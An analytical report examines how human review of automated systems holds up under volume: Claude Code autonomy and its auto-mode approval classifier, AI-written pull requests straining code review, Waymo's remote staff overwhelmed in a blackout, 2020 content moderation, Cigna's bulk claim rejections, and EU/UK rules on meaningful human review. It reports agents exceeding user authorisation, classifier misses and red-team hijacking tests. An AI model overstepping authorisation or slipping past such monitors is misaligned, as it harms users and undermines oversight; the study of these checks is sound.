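Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

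Anthropic sees this as a change of method. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, replacing a gate with a switch in the terms introduced earlier. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which requires following the work.

The same figures also fit a loss of scrutiny. A user who turns off the approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if people caught fewer mistakes overall. Users can also interrupt without checking the work closely, as with the 17% of interruptions they made because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

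The experienced users are also unusual. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that much may have trusted it more from the start. The study compares users at different levels of experience, so some of the difference could be between people who kept using the tool and people who stopped.

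Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So interventions can become rarer because the agent needs less correcting. To tell whether a drop reflects a better agent or less careful review, researchers would need to find turns that went wrong and compare how many of them new and experienced users stopped in time.

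A reviewer who supervises an agent by interrupting it may not stop it in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database takes effect long before most people could react. During the longest turns, few people will watch closely for 45 minutes. Supervision by interruption is therefore safest when actions are easy to undo. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude made that classification itself.

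Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test and compare before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the same shift may be slower or take another form. The invented office would be wrong to copy these users, because it can't take back a letter once an applicant has read it.

### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic responded to the high approval rates by automating approval. In March 2026 it launched "auto mode" as an option that administrators could enable on Team plans, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Claude can read files and edit those within the project without a check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it would block.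 The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow something dangerous.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include any that everyone missed.

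In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had good reason to build the first independent evaluation, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, around tasks that deliberately leave the user's authorisation unclear.

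On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had already chosen another setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, without limiting it to those plans.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

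This fallback is an exception trigger, and probably a fairly selective one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty blocks, so a session that reaches the limit has probably gone wrong in some way. People should notice dangerous commands more easily when those commands make up a larger share of the prompts. But a user who has been doing something else for an hour may not know what the agent was trying to do.

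#### The evidence for the change

Besides the test with planted commands, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

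That comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to share it with the company.

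Two outside companies tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack recent Claude models with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran with permission checks off, so the result is much stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

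Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work. False alarms alone could produce that figure, because at the 0.4% false-alarm rate measured in March, 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would contain at least one block.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objects to relying on an AI system for protection because it can give different answers to the same question. He prefers a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network by fixed rules. He also noticed that the default settings let Claude install software packages already on a project's list, so they would not stop an attack through a compromised package, like one that had occurred that morning.

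In its March post, Anthropic accepted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The case for it therefore depends on how many people check this carefully. The classifier is very likely an improvement for users who approve everything without looking, but the company's own evidence doesn't support the switch for a careful engineer working on a live database.

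Business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic. Because they chose to adopt it, auto mode may not be the cause. If it is, removing the prompts leaves more finished work for colleagues to review.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines that later stage of review at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

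By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

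| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |

The total number of pull requests that reviewers commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. In terms of the capacity condition, the company had too little reviewer time for the volume, and it responded both by reviewing less thoroughly and by leaving more work to software.

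A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have reviewed it carefully. They may have read everything and found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the small problems.

#### Longer waits

AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He et al. think this points to a shortage of reviewer time rather than to worse code, though AI-authored changes might also be more complex than others of similar size.

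The congestion is clearest among the slowest pull requests. Before the increase in volume, 90% of pull requests that got a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the corresponding figure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. The company sped up mainly by sending fewer changes through thorough human review, which remained slower than before the increase.

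All these are elapsed times, so they can't replace the timed pilot that the invented office needs.

#### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell a little. By these measures, quality did not decline when the company doubled output per developer and reviewed it less.

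The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because the company had made merging easier. Reverts are better evidence, but they happen only when someone notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues therefore also looked at repairs. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-authored change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same code as the AI-authored change, and they counted only fixes by the original author.

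The bigger gap is in faults that appear late. AI-authored pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. If faults appear at a steady rate and take a year on average, only about 22% of the faults in a change merged three months before the data end would have appeared by then. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, which makes this study more independent than Anthropic's reports. The main uncertainty is how much AI raised output, because developers chose when to start using it. After controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimate an increase of about 1.5 times rather than 2.09. But reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them. The company also gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had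 many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller increases.

For organisations that want similar growth, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

### Public code repositories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

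Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Much of the gap between these developers and others therefore reflects how they worked before they adopted agents.

Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of their starting level for pull requests that used AI and 46% for the rest. Both may have fallen because reviewers had less attention to give to everyone's code. The measure also falls if the same number of comments covers more lines, and the second group may include pull requests whose developers used AI without leaving a trace.

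Studies of public records differ from He and colleagues on speed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from each of the five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, even though four of the five attracted more comments. It suggests that people may give agents smaller and better-defined tasks. Another possible explanation is a lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it studied, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster than those from core members.

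Automated review doesn't clearly solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on a survey and interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. Developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up, possibly because the most overloaded teams adopt it first.

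### Limiting what comes in

Apache DataFusion, an open-source tool for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, maintainer Andrew Lamb (2026) says he believes most of the new ones came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

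Lamb used to feel that every contributor deserved a proper review, because writing a pull request took real effort and showed commitment to the project. That effort also limited how many arrived. Once a pull request took less work to create than to review, the maintainers had to find other limits:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open for review at a time, so they have to choose the ones that matter most to them.
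- The project asks agents not to submit work without meaningful human oversight, and closes such submissions more quickly.
- A script identifies prolific authors, and maintainers close their pull requests if they ignore comments or paste in unedited AI replies.
- Automatic tests run on the contributor's computing allowance instead of the project's. On some days, tests had waited more than seven hours to start, and this change cut the wait to minutes.

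Lamb also asks for changes much more often, including on pull requests that another maintainer has approved. He says maintainers increasingly approve code apparently just because an AI agent did, and that this has made the code worse. Asking for clarity can make review easier. In one case, a submission shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before it merged, and the final version showed much more clearly what had changed.

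This is one maintainer's account, and a backlog can grow even when reviewers are working faster, because its size shows only the difference between what arrives and what leaves. Lamb's examples suggest that the limits protect reviewers' time, but the number of open pull requests was still rising in December. A limit of three per person can't cap the total when new people keep arriving.

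## Cases in which there were too few reviewers

In December 2025, a surge of requests overwhelmed the remote staff of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and driverless cars blocked the road as they waited in junctions for answers. The delay caused problems at once, whereas DataFusion's maintainers could leave a pull request open for weeks with little harm. YouTube and Facebook also had too few reviewers in 2020, when they sent moderators home. The American health insurer Cigna had too few as well, and its doctors signed off far more decisions than they could have read.

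### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The worker can't steer, and the car may not follow the advice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

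According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, some signals failed as early as noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and answers took longer. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot. Like the rule change in the invented office, the power cut produced many exceptions at once.

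By default, a car that had asked for confirmation waited until somebody answered. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, questions this default in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. In Smith's view, a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, instead of moving on safely or finding a safe place to stop. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its trucks default to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

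According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, its cars can drive on and find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff. On 20 December the staff were connected but overloaded, and some cars stayed where they were. A time limit on each request would have covered both lost connections and overloaded staff.

#### Stoppages and cars

Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m., but only 829 of its robotaxis were in the affected area at any point in those hours. That is an average of almost two stoppages per car, although some cars may have had several and others none. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, misread the company's data when it reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled.

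The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says its count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by other drivers, and that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without examining each stop. So the count of 1,593 is probably higher than the number of cars waiting for an answer about a dark signal. It also doesn't show how long they waited, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once.

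In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

#### What the stalled cars did to the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the regulator, includes three incidents from the fire department's records in which Waymo cars got in the department's way.

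- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking the way and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car on the way. Staff rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
- At a fire off Grant Avenue, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher rang the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

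The first incident happened more than two hours before requests surged, so a shortage of remote staff probably didn't cause it. The timing of the other two closely matches the backlog.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline. Dispatchers knew which cars were blocking an ambulance, but while they were on hold they couldn't tell the company which ones to move first.

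This had happened on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. If the company had treated that evening as a failed drill, it might have found the weakness six months earlier.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are too low because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

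#### About 70 people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The company hasn't published the number for the night of the power cut. About half the agents work in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services.

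Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds (an invented figure). Then 70 agents could give 140 answers a minute, enough for each of the 3,000 cars to ask about once every 21 minutes. If 800 cars in a blackout each asked every five minutes, they would make 160 requests a minute, more than the agents could answer even if no cars in other cities needed help. The agents' real capacity would be lower, since they can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for.

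Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because a car usually resolves the problem itself before an agent responds.

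That point is reasonable for driving but doesn't apply to staffing. A regulator who wants to know whether 70 people can cope with a blackout needs the peak request rate, the time per answer and the share of requests that cars resolve alone. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase capacity.

#### Fewer requests, more people or an earlier halt

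Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request remote assistance less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, its product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Another new tool raises an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

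The case for removing the confirmations is strong if they rarely changed what a car did. By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a review that almost never finds a fault isn't worth a blocked junction. But Waymo hasn't published how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, so outsiders can't tell whether the check was useful. At least engineers made the decision in advance, instead of letting it depend on how long the queue grew.

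Its weakness is that it deals with only one known question. An earthquake could raise others about rubble, closed roads or people directing traffic by hand, and could also cut the cars' connection.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the hearing, said Waymo needed to expand its staff and be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Extra staff would make short surges easier to absorb, but a company that planned for the worst hour with staff alone would have to train a lot of people and then pay them to sit idle.

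Adding people might also help little if the queue works badly. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could waste an agent's time on a car that can't move until the one in front does.

Having more remote agents would not ensure that their answers are correct. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

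Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that Waymo had suffered an "operational management failure" and should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't immediately cancelled trips because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It also said the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

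Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and the ambulance met the stalled car soon after 5:14, so a halt at the first sign of a backlog might have come too late to help the ambulance. Most of the incidents reported to the city happened between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, when cars still had to pass dark traffic signals to get off the streets. To prevent most of the harm, Waymo would have had to stop taking passengers in mid-afternoon. It had reason to consider this at about 3 p.m., when it began returning some cars to the depot after its own buildings lost power.

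With an earlier halt, riders lose the service on days when the cars would have run without trouble. But it works whatever kind of help the cars need, and it requires no extra staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes such a rule in its own letter to Markey. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer robotaxis, bring in more people or pass work to another centre. Automatically taking cars off the road once remote staff reach a set workload seems the best general safeguard of the three, provided that cars can also pull over safely without a reply from staff.

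Waymo had more trouble in San Francisco in 2026. The mayor asked for statewide emergency standards after gridlock involving its cars on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). On 18 November, the company paused service during heavy rain after cars had stopped in flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A shortage of remote staff may have had nothing to do with either incident, but the blackout setting could not have helped a car facing a flood. Waymo came much closer to what Koopman had asked for the following week, when it announced a pause before the storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

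### Content moderation in spring 2020

Unlike Waymo, where the work increased and the staff stayed the same, YouTube and Facebook ran short of reviewers in March 2020 because they sent moderators home during the pandemic. Many couldn't do the job there, partly because some of the material was too sensitive to review outside an office. Facebook normally had about 15,000 reviewers, most of them employed by contractors, and too many were absent at once for a deputy to cover.

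Both companies already used software and users' reports to find posts that might break their rules. With few reviewers, each company had to choose what the software would do with posts that a person would normally have judged.

YouTube's August 2020 post *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* described a choice between enforcing too little and enforcing too much. YouTube chose to remove more videos, deliberately accepting lower accuracy on subjects such as violent extremism and child safety. To limit the harm from mistakes, it generally didn't give uploaders a strike, a formal penalty against the account, when no person had reviewed the video.

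YouTube's transparency reports give the results:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Successful appeals quadrupled while removals less than doubled, so the software almost certainly made more mistakes than the people had, but it is unclear how many more. Only 1.4% of the removed videos were reinstated, but people appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true share of wrongful removals could be well above 1.4% and well below 49%.

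Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the second quarter shows the opposite error, too little enforcement, in some categories. The company acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content on Facebook in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, which it owns, the number fell from 1.3 million to about 275,000. Action against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram fell by about half. Facebook explained that it relied heavily on people to judge such material, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies.

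In the same quarter, Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, up from 9.6 million, as it used more automation. Whether a company acted on more or less content when it had too few reviewers varied by subject, depending on how much the software could do alone.

Wrongful removals were easier to see than harmful posts that stayed up. A person whose video disappears can complain, and YouTube kept enough staff on appeals to hear them, but a harmful post that stays up produces no such record. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring, so its figures for restored posts were a weaker measure than usual of wrongful removals. It also stopped measuring how common some kinds of violating content were, including graphic violence, because it gave its remaining reviewers more urgent work. Dropping the random sample in the invented office involves the same tradeoff.

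Both platforms responded by bringing human reviewers back. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* in September 2020 that the company was returning more work to human moderators. By the third quarter, Instagram was again acting on about 1.3 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content.

### Cigna's bulk rejections

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article described a system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. PXDX used a matching rule rather than a model that had learned from data. If the codes didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to be turned down. No reviewers were missing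 at Cigna, and there was no sudden surge in claims.

The doctors could sign off these rejections in batches without opening a patient's file. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken about 25,000 hours. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a single month.

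Cigna kept up with the volume of claims by cutting the time per review to almost nothing. Claims didn't have to wait, so no backlog formed that would have revealed the problem. Patients received bills for care they had expected their insurance to cover, and had to appeal if they wanted Cigna to pay. Cigna had expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that it didn't use artificial intelligence. It also said nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has had to pay for one test may decide against the next.

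The rejections could have been correct even with an average review time of 1.2 seconds. A mismatched code can be a clerical error, which a rule can identify without a doctor's help. In that case, it would be honest to call the decision automatic and leave the doctor's name off it.

Patients in California filed a proposed class action in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. The ruling didn't settle how the doctors had worked, because a judge at that stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case.

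### How the cases compare

| | Waymo, 2025 | YouTube and Facebook, 2020 | Cigna, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sent work to people | Cars unsure about dark signals | Software flags and users' reports | Codes that didn't match a list |
| People available | Unknown that night; about 70 worldwide two months later | Far fewer than usual | Company doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim |
| What happened without a proper review | Some cars stood in the road | Software removed more, or the company acted on less | Doctors signed rejections in bulk |
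| Main harm | Blocked ambulance, fire crews and buses | Wrongful removals, and probably more harmful posts left up | Bills for patients, an unknown share of them wrongly |
| Response | Fewer requests, faster alerts, a better hotline | Moderators returned | Cigna defended the system; litigation followed |

The default largely determined how soon outsiders noticed the problem. Residents posted videos of Waymo's stalled cars the same evening. YouTube's wrongful removals appeared in its figures within months because people appealed. Reporters needed internal records to learn how quickly Cigna's doctors worked.

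All three cases involve large organisations with many reviewers. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which one named reviewer's absence stopped a check on an AI system or reduced it to a formality. This is only weak evidence that such absences are harmless. When a small office's only qualified reviewer is on leave, the office may hold its letters for a week or let a colleague approve them unread, and neither would attract a reporter or a regulator.

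These cases can't show how often review fails for lack of people. They became public because something went visibly wrong at a well-known company. Waymo says its confirmations worked in smaller outages, which led to no hearings. But the failure of Waymo's hotline in June 2025 also went largely unnoticed, and the city described it only in a footnote to its filing on the December blackout. To estimate how often review fails this way, a regulator would also need records from ordinary days, including how many requests arrived, how long each waited and what happened to those that nobody answered in time.

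## What laws and official guidance require

Laws on AI review mostly deal with who the reviewer is and what power they have. Few limit a reviewer's workload or require cover when the reviewer is away. An organisation can depart from official advice without breaking the law, so it matters whether a text is binding.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so the Act would probably cover the invented office if it were in the EU.

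Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Ofqual's advisers, who could look at grades but not change how the algorithm produced them, would have lacked the authority. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

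Neither article sets a minimum review time or limits a reviewer's workload, and neither requires deployers to appoint a deputy or measure how many faults their reviewers catch. A lawyer might argue that "necessary support" includes enough hours to do the job, but the Act doesn't define the phrase, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses.

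If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss 4%. They will miss more if the same lookalikes fool both. The Act doesn't specify how long either person must spend on the check. It also doesn't provide for absences, so an authority with only two qualified people can't act on a match when one is away.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. The postponement depended on an amending law, the AI Omnibus, taking effect before 2 August 2026, which it did on 27 July.

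Guidance on the Act adds little about how to carry out a review. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft, involving a person doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. An office therefore can't avoid the oversight duties by having someone sign the letters. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. If the Commission formally adopts such a standard as a reference, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

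### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a system makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and it must provide safeguards. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on whether a person really took part in the decision.

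Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Having a person make the final decision may therefore not be enough to keep the process from counting as automated.

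The largest recent penalty doesn't settle how much human review is enough, because it concerned decisions that reportedly had none. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber's systems had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without human involvement. Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says people are now involved in these decisions. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

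In 2023, Amsterdam's appeal court ruled on a case that drivers had brought against Uber. It found that human involvement in some decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

#### The UK test

UK law has allowed automated decisions on more grounds than EU law since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as Mills & Reeve explain, but it still requires safeguards. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

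The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what counts as meaningful human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. The ICO expects this for every decision and rejects occasional spot checks because they would leave some decisions unreviewed.

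By that test, the invented office makes 1,880 solely automated decisions a day. The random sample of 40 doesn't reduce that number, because reviewers read those letters after the office has posted them. The 120 flagged letters would probably not count as solely automated if reviewers spent 12 minutes on each with the file open. Reviewers who spent 1.2 seconds, the average for Cigna's doctors, could hardly have considered the relevant data. But the draft sets no minimum time and no maximum workload, and it doesn't deal with absent reviewers.

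The office might still be allowed to send the other letters unread. UK law restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health information in many benefit claims. Where the law permits an automated decision, applicants must be able to comment on it, challenge it and have a person review it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives organisations a month to act on such a request. They can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but staff absence is not among the grounds for an extension.

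The ICO also advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions that people challenge. Frequent changes suggest a problem with the AI system. The rate of changes is a weaker test of the reviewers, because a reviewer who wrongly upholds every decision makes the system look good.

Organisations seem to find it hard to prove that a review was real. The ICO heard at a meeting on automated recruitment that a key challenge was showing that human involvement wasn't tokenistic, and the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of human involvement inconsistently. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. A signature alone would be a poor record, for the same reasons that Cigna's approvals were uninformative.

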